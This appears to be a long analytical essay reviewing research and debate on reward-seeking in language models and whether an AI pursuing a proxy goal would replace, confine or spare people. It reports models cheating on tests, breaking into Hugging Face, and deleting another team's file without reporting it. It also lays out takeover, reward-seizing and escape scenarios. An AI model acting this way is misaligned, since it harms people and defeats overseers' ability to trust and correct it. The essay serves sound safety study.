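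The researchers tested the method's reliability on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this error to that version's weak training and to gpt-oss-120b's lean toward the grader before they trained it.

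A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. It was 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. This matched Redwood's impression that training had changed the gpt-oss model more deeply. The documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned, so learning to cheat had apparently made them favour graders more in general.

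There are other reasons for caution. The rise across the o3 run was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others, and the evidence for it comes from that single run. Retraining also made both versions of the early checkpoint break their promises much less often, perhaps because honesty came up so often in the documents. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect.

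The Olmo result might mean that this kind of training doesn't always make a model seek reward, or it could reflect the difficulty of the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model may only mean that the setup was poor. Models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task, even when they could state them when asked directly.

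Evidence from inside other models suggests that o3 isn't unique. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is good evidence that the representation influenced the model's behaviour, though a model could use its knowledge of graders without wanting their approval above everything else.

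### Varied training

Mallen and Shlegeris expected varied training to favour reward-seeking over a collection of separate habits, and researchers have begun to put arguments of this kind into mathematical form. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads in a population. Here the population is all the outputs a model might produce. Let *s* be how much of a trait an output has, and *w* the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's frequency. The change in the average level of the trait is then

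Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w* Δ*s*]

The first term is the covariance of the two, which is positive when training favours outputs that have more of the trait. The second is the average change in the trait within the outputs themselves, which is zero if the same output always gets the same trait score. For example, if half of a model's outputs contain reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those 10% more common and the others 10% less common, the covariance is 0.05 and the share of outputs with such reasoning rises from 50% to 55%.

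The reasoning would spread just as fast if it only tended to occur in the outputs that scored higher, without causing the higher scores. This is a more exact version of the argument that an AI could come to like whatever went along with success.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if developers divide training equally among twenty kinds of task, each with its own trick for getting a high score, each trick helps in only a twentieth of the training, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in all of it.

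*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be for that reasoning to take over. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between cases where it takes over and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. So in this toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

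If this prediction is right, narrow habits are less likely to survive training, but the same isn't clearly true of good motives. Trying to do what the user wants also works across all twenty kinds of task, except where the graders make mistakes. How much reward-seeking we should expect therefore depends on how accurate the graders are as well as how varied the tasks are.

### Models that rarely cheat

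The o3 checkpoints were unfinished models. Developers usually give a model safety training before they release it, and this might remove a tendency to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would do so reliably, since a reward-seeker could simply learn what the safety graders reward, like Alex in Cotra's story. Their own data suggest that released models vary, because the original gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader far more than the original Kimi K2.5 did. (The comparison is a rough one, because the documents were all about OpenAI, and Kimi's developer is Moonshot.)

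Cheating rates vary even more. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 20 models that had chances to cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

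All of these companies pretrain their models on human text and then use extensive reinforcement learning, so that general recipe can't determine how much a model cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training and alignment methods make the difference. That is encouraging, since developers can change their methods.

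However, a low rate of cheating doesn't show that a model isn't seeking reward. Alexander Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, explains why in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). A model that seeks reward might notice that it could write the expected answers into its program, but solve the problem properly because a grader would probably catch the cheating. Conversely, a famous game-playing agent steered its boat in circles to collect points. This was cheating in the sense that its designers hadn't intended it, but the agent had no concept of a reward to seek.

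Meinke thinks that today's models are mostly reward-seekers, and that they will misbehave when they expect graders to be absent or easy to fool. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded them for that, so he concludes that they worked out that it would help their score. If he is right, the models found a new way to pursue an existing aim, which is one sign of a goal. But a model could also break into a system because it is determined to finish its task, without considering its score.

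One of Gray Swan's scenarios suggests why the difference matters to people. As Faisal describes it, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent that cared only about its score would have left the file alone when it expected a check, but one that cared about the other team would have done so even if it was sure nobody would check.

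There is also evidence that training can spread good behaviour. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas outside their training, and OpenAI reports that the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, but got much weaker results on newer models. They suspect their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

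These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning must wear away whatever concern for people a model has learned from text. The effect depends on what developers reward, and they can reward honesty as well as passing tests. But a model would also do better on tests of good behaviour if it had become better at guessing what safety graders like. Højmark's method could help to distinguish this from concern for people. Researchers could teach the improved model that its graders now reward flattery while its users want the truth, then check whether it still tells users the truth.

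## Would a proxy goal pursued to the limit still need people?

For now, a model that wants approval can get it only from the people and programs that grade it. A much more capable AI would have other ways to get it, and a living person who is free to disapprove is rarely the easiest source. If the AI can best satisfy its goal without regard to people's welfare or survival, then it is in effect indifferent to them, even though the goal is about people.

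Writers often assume that the answer is no. *IABIED Book Review* examines the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book claim by claim, but assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction, because its author hasn't seen a good argument to the contrary. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to seek "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes" and to see little use in keeping humans around. But approval is a familiar purpose, and people already supply it, so it takes some argument to show that an AI that wanted approval would stop needing them.

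### From persuading raters to replacing them

Suppose an AI that seeks approval is answering the man with the mole. While it is weak, it does best by mostly giving sound advice, with some extra confidence because raters like that. As it learns what persuades each rater, it has less need to work out whether the mole is dangerous, and no need at all if it can make any answer convincing. But it still can't count on approval, because some raters will check its claims and others will be in a bad mood.

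An AI with more power over people could change the raters themselves. Drugs or brain surgery might make them approve of every answer, regardless of quality, and selective breeding might do the same over generations. Altered raters would still need food and sleep, so simulated raters would probably take fewer resources. A simulated rater could be a detailed copy of a human mind or a short program that always approves, depending on what qualifies as a rater under the AI's goal. If the goal is a high recorded score, the AI doesn't need raters at all, because it can write the score into memory itself.

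How far the AI would go depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants living people to approve, simulations are no use to it, but altered people are. Ordinary training doesn't offer a model these options, so ratings don't settle how its goal would treat them. (Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are a substitute of the same kind, for a goal about smiles.)

Keeping people around also takes fewer of an AI's resources than it might seem, because people feed and house themselves. An AI that leaves them alone gives up only the use of their land, energy and atoms, and accepts the risk that they will interfere. Until it can build substitutes for its raters and defend those substitutes, it does better by keeping the raters content, so the collapse argument applies only to an AI powerful enough to do both.

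### Dividing a fixed budget

Whether people get anything depends on the shape of the goal as well as on what it mentions. The simplest goals count something, such as approvals, and value the millionth as much as the first. Suppose an AI has a fixed budget B, and that one unit of option i costs c_i and produces v_i of whatever the goal counts. If the AI spends b_i on option i, the total value is

V = Σ (v_i / c_i) b_i, where Σ b_i = B

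Moving resources to an option with more value per unit of resources (v_i / c_i) always raises V. The AI can keep raising V this way until it has put all its resources into the option with the highest ratio.

For example, suppose the budget is 1,000 units a year. A person living freely takes 10 units to support and gives 50 approvals, or 5 per unit. A simulated rater takes 1 unit to run and gives 1,000. If the AI spends everything on people, it supports 100 of them and gets 5,000 approvals. An even split gets it 502,500. It gets the most approvals, a million, by spending everything on simulations and nothing on people.

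Giving real approval more weight than simulated approval doesn't guarantee that the AI will still need people. Suppose its goal counts a simulated approval as a hundredth of a real one. Simulations then produce a value of 10 per unit of budget, while people produce 5. People produce more only if a simulated approval counts for less than a two-hundredth of a real one. Because the goal is linear, the whole budget goes to whichever option produces more per unit, except in a tie.

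Even if simulations don't count, the AI still has to choose how to keep people. A confined and drugged person might take 2 units of resources to keep and give 1,000 approvals, or 500 per unit, compared with 5 per unit for someone living freely. The AI would then use all its resources to keep people confined and drugged.

The result is different if the goal has a separate term for each option, with diminishing returns to each. A common way to write this uses logarithms:

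V = Σ w_i ln(x_i)

Here x_i is the amount of option i, and w_i is the weight the goal gives it. Spending b_i buys b_i / c_i units, and ln(b_i / c_i) equals ln(b_i) − ln(c_i), so the price only subtracts a constant and doesn't affect how the AI should divide its budget. A little more spending on option i adds value at the rate w_i / b_i. In the best plan this rate is the same for every option, since otherwise the AI could gain by moving resources. That gives

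b_i = B × w_i / Σ w_j

Suppose the goal gives a weight of 1 to the number of living raters and 99 to the number of simulated ones. Living raters then get 1% of the budget. If the budget is 1,000 units, that is 10 units, enough for one person. If it is a billion units, that is 10 million, enough for a million people. If each person needed twice as many units, the AI would still use the same total on people and keep half as many.

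Diminishing returns protect people here only because people's approvals have their own term in the goal. If the goal were the natural logarithm of all approvals added together, the AI would still do best by making the total as large as possible. The goal's value would be about 8.5 with 5,000 approvals from people and 13.8 with a million from simulations, so people would again get nothing.

The logarithm also favors keeping people unusually strongly, because its value falls without limit as the number of living raters approaches zero. An AI with that goal would give up almost anything to keep the last rater. Replacing ln(x) with ln(1 + x) removes this feature. With the same weights and costs and a budget of 100 units, the AI then spends nothing on people, because even the last unit it spends on simulations adds more value than the first unit spent on a person would. With a budget of 100,000,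 it spends about 990 units on people. So an AI of this kind might treat people better as its budget grew, which an AI with the linear goal would never do.

We don't know what form an AI's goals would take. A linear goal, where each additional unit is worth as much as the last, is easy to imagine because developers often score models by counting things, such as tests passed. But most human tastes have diminishing returns, and an AI that acquired several goals in training might well value each one separately.

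### Mink

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the collapse argument with a parable about a company, Galvanic, that trains a chatbot, Mink, to delight its users so that they will keep paying. They then consider what Mink would want if it became superintelligent, and tell the story several times, each time with more complications in the link between training and Mink's preferences.

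With no complications, Mink's goal is exactly what the company trained it to produce, which is delighted users. This goal requires living people, but they don't have to be free. Mink would get delight more efficiently from people on drugs, or from people it had bred to express delight and housed in cheap cages, than from free people going about their lives.

With a minor complication, Mink prefers something that real users supplied during training but that other sources could supply too. It would build synthetic conversation partners that express more delight than any human. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the book that explains how this could happen. Training finds mechanisms in the network that steer it toward cheerful responses, but an AI running on them wouldn't care about cheerfulness itself. Once it was smarter, it would "invent new interactions"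 that it liked better than anything in training. With another complication, Mink might prefer strange strings of text to anything resembling a conversation, and then it wouldn't need even the synthetic partners.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that real training would add further complications, until nobody could have guessed the result. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, treats any particular route to a bad goal as one example of how things could go wrong. Mink would also have good reason to hide its tastes. Scott Alexander writes in his review of the book that Mink would lie even if it really wanted "perfect optimized partners".

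Barnett and colleagues complain that these vignettes take up more than 1,400 words and that the chapter around them presents essentially no empirical research. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also finds the argument unintuitive, since a system trained to do something would more naturally come to prefer that to something vastly different. These are reasonable objections to the synthetic partners and the strange strings, but they don't affect the version with no complications, where Mink wants exactly what training rewarded and people still end up in cages.

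That version depends instead on Mink having one linear goal and nothing else that matters to it. A messy training process might complicate Mink's goals in a helpful way, by leaving it with some separate concern for the users it had talked to. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a random complication is very unlikely to be the one we need, but concern for users wouldn't be random in a model that learned from human writing and spent its training talking to users.

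### Would a real AI go that far?

Nina Panickssery raises a different objection in *Book Review*, that real models don't pursue any goal to the extreme. She reads the pessimists as saying that even a slightly wrong goal would be terrible, and replies that this makes sense only for an AI that pursues its goal perfectly consistently and at all costs. Training may never produce anything close to such an AI. Current models sometimes do strange and harmful things, but not coherently, as a system maximising something would.

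Panickssery also disputes how Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to get there. They argue that harder and more varied tasks require more general abilities, and that an AI that learns to succeed at such tasks learns to want things, because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing". She answers that training can find increasingly general solutions without finding the most general one, and that nobody knows that the most general one would have a single goal. If a model did develop a single goal, she would expect it to be something like following instructions, since most of its training tasks have that in common. She sees no reason such a model would lock people up and force them to issue as many instructions as possible.

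Pessimists answer in part that developers have strong incentives to train for persistence. A customer who gives an AI a week's work doesn't want it to give up at the first obstacle. But persistence at a task isn't the same as having one overriding goal, so this doesn't fully answer her.

People can lose out to substitutes without anyone being ruthless. In Soares's example of cars replacing horses, the buyers mostly chose the better of two ways of getting around, rather than trying to maximise transport above all else. An AI with moderate ambitions could similarly come to prefer simulated users to real ones, especially if it made the choice many times.

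People could replace horses with cars without attacking the horses, but an AI that replaced people would have to take things from them that they need to live. Developers train models not to harm or deceive people, so a moderate AI would have to overcome any reluctance this training produced. Panickssery objects that the book, in its story of a superintelligence called Sable, treats the results of such training as shallow inhibitions and some alien goal as what Sable really wants. I don't see a good reason to assume this either. If a reluctance to harm people is one of the AI's motives, it counts along with the others, and it might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes in an AI that doesn't push any single motive to the limit.

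### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines programmers who connect an AI's reward to a physical button on a wall, let the AI watch through a video feed, and press the button a few times. He expects the AI to want them to press it again, as someone who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it. The press is easy to notice and comes immediately before the reward, so it is a much easier goal to instil than helpfulness.

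People could get a lot of work out of such an AI. In one of his examples, the programmers give it $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion. They wait a year after the withdrawal while lawyers and accountants look for foul play. The AI doesn't care about their interests, but as long as it can't manipulate them or get at the button, it has to do what they ask to get the button pressed.

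Byrnes isn't sure what the AI would do once it had the power to do something else. It might force people to press the button over and over, or drug or brainwash them into wanting to. It might be satisfied with a robot that pressed the button, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans if it could, so that nobody could interfere. Or it might "domesticate" us into a species that looks much like ours and loves pressing buttons. He rates the s-risk (a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale) as very low.

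His uncertainty comes from how he thinks the AI would learn. It chooses a plan using its current picture of the world and sense of what is valuable. After carrying out the plan, it adjusts its sense of value toward the reward it received. So if it built a robot presser and the presses brought reward, it would come to like robot pressers. But before building one, it has to judge a situation unlike any it has experienced, and such judgments are hard to predict. They matter most when the AI can't undo its choice, for instance because it has rewritten part of itself. It might also avoid some experiences because they would change its goals, as people avoid addictive drugs.

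The endings vary a great deal in whether people survive, though the goal and the button are always the same. People don't stay in charge in any of them, because people with power could always decide to destroy the button. Unlike a simply indifferent AI, this one pays close attention to humans as a possible threat to its reward.

A commenter doubted that the AI would keep wanting button presses, since many human addicts wish they could stop wanting their drug. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives, whereas his setup removes the AI's other drives before anyone presses the button. The AI in his example therefore has almost nothing in it that would oppose the worst plans. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal from human text when reinforcement learning begins.

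Language models also never see anyone press a button. Their training is closer to a variant in which the programmers pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as if it came from the act of sending. Byrnes expects this AI to find sending good emails satisfying in itself, as a hungry person enjoys swallowing food. He still thinks it would try to get a copy of itself onto the internet and gain power. But his predictions are about AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, and it isn't clear how many apply to language models.

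### Agents that take over their own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue for a similar conclusion about a broader class of agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses. Either its reward depends on the number the box displays, or it depends on the number the camera sees.

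The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. (Yudkowsky's AI runs the same experiment when it presses the button while the pedestal is empty.) The reward goes up to 1, so the agent learns that the reward depends only on what the camera sees, and from then on it has a reason to control that.

Cohen and colleagues' argument requires that the agent be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how the world works, plan rationally under uncertainty, and understand what it could gain from experiments. Its inductive bias must not strongly favour the hypothesis its developers would like it to believe, and it must be able to test the hypotheses without giving up much reward. The actions available to it must make it possible to take over the reward. They also assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people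 who tried to stop it, if winning were possible at all.

An agent that can get the maximum reward of 1 with a piece of paper would still be dangerous, because it wants its reward to stay at 1 and someone might take the paper away. Better defences would always make that slightly less likely. If the chance of losing control is one in a million, the agent can use more energy to make it one in two million. An agent that cares about nothing else would keep doing this with energy that people need to grow food. Cohen and colleagues also describe how an agent with only an internet connection could start by setting up unmonitored helpers, one of which might obtain a robot to replace the human operator and deliver high reward.

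Several of these assumptions are plausible for a superintelligence. The assumption about inductive bias is the hardest to judge for language models, because pretraining on human text might strongly bias them toward goals about people. The argument also applies only to agents that plan to obtain reward, and Turner denies that ordinary reinforcement learning produces them. The late o3 checkpoint shows that a language model can adjust its behaviour to what it believes its grader wants, but Højmark and colleagues didn't give it a chance to replace the grader.

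### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

People can lose out even when an AI's goal isn't about reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about many features of the world and gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, and the AI keeps improving the ones in its goal as long as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could take resources from it to improve a feature in the goal.

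Pursuing a proxy goal can make a person better off at first and worse off later. Suppose a woman's wellbeing is ln(a) + ln(h), where a and h are the units of resources that go into her entertainment and her health, and a + h can't exceed 10. She starts with 1 unit of entertainment and 5 of health, which leaves 4 units idle. An AI that aims only to increase her entertainment uses the idle units first, which raises her wellbeing from 1.6 to 3.2. After that, it can add entertainment only by taking units from her health. Her wellbeing drops to 2.2 when health is down to 1 unit and to −2.3 when health is down to 0.01 units, and it keeps falling without limit as health approaches zero.

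Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the person does better if the goal includes every feature, or if she can keep updating it as the world changes. Developers now do roughly the second when they notice a fault in a model and retrain it, but this works only while the AI lets them retrain it.

The theorem assumes that the omitted features do not contribute to the ones in the goal. In practice, the AI would protect anything it needed. If only a living woman could enjoy the entertainment, the AI would keep her healthy enough to enjoy it. Her safety would then depend on whether the AI could find a substitute for her.

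In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against a proxy. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the standard for comparison. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised language models against them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

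They measured the pressure by how far the model's outputs had shifted from those of the original model. If KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of such a shift, let d be its square root. One method of optimising is to generate n replies and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the change in the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

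For reinforcement learning, the formula was closer to R(d) = d(α − β ln d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 replies. It would return to its starting value at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Larger reward models and more rating data both improved the results.

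Later work found that the problem is common but that developers can reduce it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored each reply with several reward models and relied on the more pessimistic scores. This practically eliminated over-optimisation when they chose the best of many replies, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles help less when all the reward models make the same mistake. Models that learn from the same people may well share those people's mistakes, as the rater who trusted a confident tone suggests.

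These experiments are good evidence that a proxy that works well when optimised lightly can fail when optimised heavily. But they involved only text, and the models could not alter a rater or overwrite a score. They also show that people can avoid over-optimisation if they have a better measure than the proxy and stop when that measure peaks. If an AI controlled its own reward, nobody would be in a position to stop it that way.

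### What would prevent collapse

A goal that required real people would rule out simulations and overwritten scores, but not altered or captive people. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what an AI's concern for its creators could look like with just one simple complication. The AI might freeze us in amber, or keep us alive against our will. Or it might stop us reproducing and make the last generation modestly comfortable while it took the rest of the universe. To rule out these endings, the goal would have to require people who are free to live as they choose and to disapprove of the AI. An AI that wanted honest approval from people it hadn't manipulated would come fairly close to having such a goal. Wanting that kind of approval isn't far-fetched, because human writing is full of characters who want to deserve praise, not just to receive it.

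Collapse is also less likely if the AI needs only a little to satisfy its goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested a way to arrange this, which *Reward button alignment* quotes. The AI would value secret strings of numbers that people had generated before building it and could quickly destroy if it tried to seize them. It couldn't forge these tokens. The first would give it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second 99% of what remained, and so on.

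Suppose that losing the next token means losing all the later ones too. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of this, it is worth at most 0.98 of the maximum, even if success would bring every future token. If cooperating carries a risk of less than 1%, it is worth more than 0.9801, because the next token alone is worth 0.99 and the AI has more than a 99% chance of getting it. The AI therefore cooperates, but by a tiny margin. As Bostrom recognised, it might not trust people to hand over the tokens. If it thought there was a 3% chance that they wouldn't, cooperating would be worth at most 0.97, and rebelling at a 2% risk could be the better choice. Byrnes adds that developers don't know how to give an AI a chosen utility function (a rule for how much it values each outcome). He thinks they could use reinforcement learning to get a version of the tokens to work, but that it would be only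 slightly better than a button.

Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy the AI preferences that are easy to satisfy is more practical. Developers would ask the AI what it wants, run experiments to check, and provide whatever is easy to provide. The main drawback, as Redwood acknowledges, is that the AI may have another goal. If it mostly wants things that are easy to provide but would also like to disempower its developers, providing those things leaves it free to concentrate on disempowering them. Even a want that is easy to satisfy could be dangerous in the kind of agent Cohen and colleagues describe, which would never treat its supply as secure enough.

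An AI that cares only about its current task has much less reason to secure anything. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for their premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If that premise is false, an AI could want a high score for its answer about the mole and not care what happens afterward. It would gain nothing by conquering the world to protect a score that it will have in a minute.

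Cohen had explored this idea with Badri Vellambi and Hutter in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their agent works with a human operator in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the task. Its goal covers only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from what happens outside afterwards. Developers want agents that can do longer tasks with more access to the world, and both changes weaken this protection. An AI with a month to run a company has time to interfere with whoever grades it. Meinke's example of models that broke into Hugging Face suggests that even an AI whose goal doesn't extend to the distant future could do serious damage to complete its current task.

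The remaining possibility is a system that doesn't maximise. Panickssery thinks ordinary training may produce one, and developers could try to build one. Jessica Taylor proposed a design in *Quantilizers* (2016). The AI starts with the range of plans that a person might plausibly come up with, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks one at random from the top 1%. No plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the human plans. If only one plan in a billion involves replacing the raters, a maximiser would still choose it every time if it ranked first, but Taylor's AI would have at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it.

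Developers already do something similar to quantilizing when they penalise a model in reinforcement learning for moving too far from the original. But the usual penalty limits the average shift, not how much more likely any single output can become. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward model enormously overrates a few outputs, a language model can get an extremely high average score by producing them very rarely, while staying close to the original and being no more useful. The reward models they tested didn't seem to make such errors, but the paper warns that future ones might. A quantilizer avoids the problem, but it gives up some performance, and the risk adds up if it makes millions of decisions. Companies that compete on how much their AI can do may not want to settle for a random choice from the top 1%.

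## If an AI cared about people slightly or wrongly, what would happen to them?

A messy training process could leave an AI with some weak concern for people themselves, alongside much stronger goals that have nothing to do with them. Whether that concern would save anyone depends on how much sparing us would interfere with the AI's other goals, and on what exactly it cared about.

### The price of sparing humanity

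Yudkowsky has worked out what it would cost an AI that enclosed the sun in solar collectors to leave Earth its sunlight. The AI would need a gap the size of Earth's disc in a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. If r is Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d is its distance from the sun (150 million km), the gap takes up this share of the sphere:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 0.00000000045

An AI that captured all of the Sun's energy would give up less than half a billionth of it by letting Earth keep its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would refuse, so the small size of a request isn't enough reason to expect someone to grant it.

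But plenty of rich people give far more than half a billionth of their money to causes they care about. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argues that an AI would probably care a little about something that required sparing us. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth liveable might slow the AI down by about a month. Distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so the delay would lose it a few of them, out of a vast number.

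Even a faint preference can outweigh a cost this low. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks we would willingly spend much more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist.

The resources an AI would devote to people would depend on how strongly it cared about them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take even less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, but many people would regard that as death.

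### Why an AI might be a little kind

Christiano gave his reasons for expecting some kindness in a longer exchange with Soares, also in 2023. By kindness he means caring whether weak creatures that already exist get what they want. For example, people care a little about what actual cows want, not just about having cow-shaped things around. He thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to such kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. This surprised him because humans, the one intelligent species we have observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

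He also argued that messy preferences make some kindness more likely. If an AI has a thousand unrelated preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the preferences all came from the same source, so that either all were kind or none were, the chance would be only 0.1%. There would also be little training pressure to remove a kind preference that barely reduced the AI's performance.

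Christiano relies on a very modest form of the human-data objection. Evolution was not directed at making people kind, but developers train models to imitate humans who are known to be kind, and they reward models for treating users well. He needs this training to produce only a trillionth of the care that developers want. He accepts one opposing argument, which is that evolution shaped us while we were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. He agrees that if they trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap, it would stop being kind.

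Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought three causes were each more likely than an AI killing us for resources because it didn't care about us at all. AIs might fight each other, and one that stopped to protect people might lose to one that didn't. A fairly weak AI might kill people to win power or to carry out a threat. Or an AI might want something incompatible with our survival, such as to turn Earth into a giant data centre.

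### Soares's replies

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought few of the many ways to satisfy preferences would suit us. For example, an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether to let the baby grow up. An AI that grants everybody wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well.

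He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they wanted, but not if he could instead spend the same $5 on giving them what they wanted in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. So an AI might neglect a preference, no matter how few resources it took to satisfy, because it would rather use those resources for something similar that it liked better.

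An AI that cared about people slightly or wrongly could replace us with imitations that it preferred. Soares thinks that people who set out to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a similar attitude to humanity might turn us into something that only resembled us. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he counts replacement by an "optimized facsimile" as killing us.

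Christiano replied that when people try to help creatures who can talk, they usually ask them what they want and try something else if the creatures hate the plan. He argued that an AI wouldn't need a full theory of human values to find out that we don't want it to murder us. Soares answered that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. By then he had moved slightly toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them. He gave the argument for this at least one chance in a thousand.

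Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more radical objection. He expected an AI's idea of kindness to change as it thought harder, until it had no particular reason to favour the beings that already existed. It might prefer idealised humans, which for a language model could mean minds even better at producing internet text. Greenblatt replied that, by the same reasoning, humans who thought for long enough would choose to end humanity, which he found implausible. His reply works against the claim that reflection always destroys kindness, but it is less convincing for an AI that started with a different idea of kindness from ours.

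### A narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares develop Soares's side of the argument on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever their training text mentions, but they consider what might happen if one did and devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, and humanity would end the first time someone wished for it. It might keep people apart to stop them killing each other, and most might then ruin their own minds with badly chosen wishes. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

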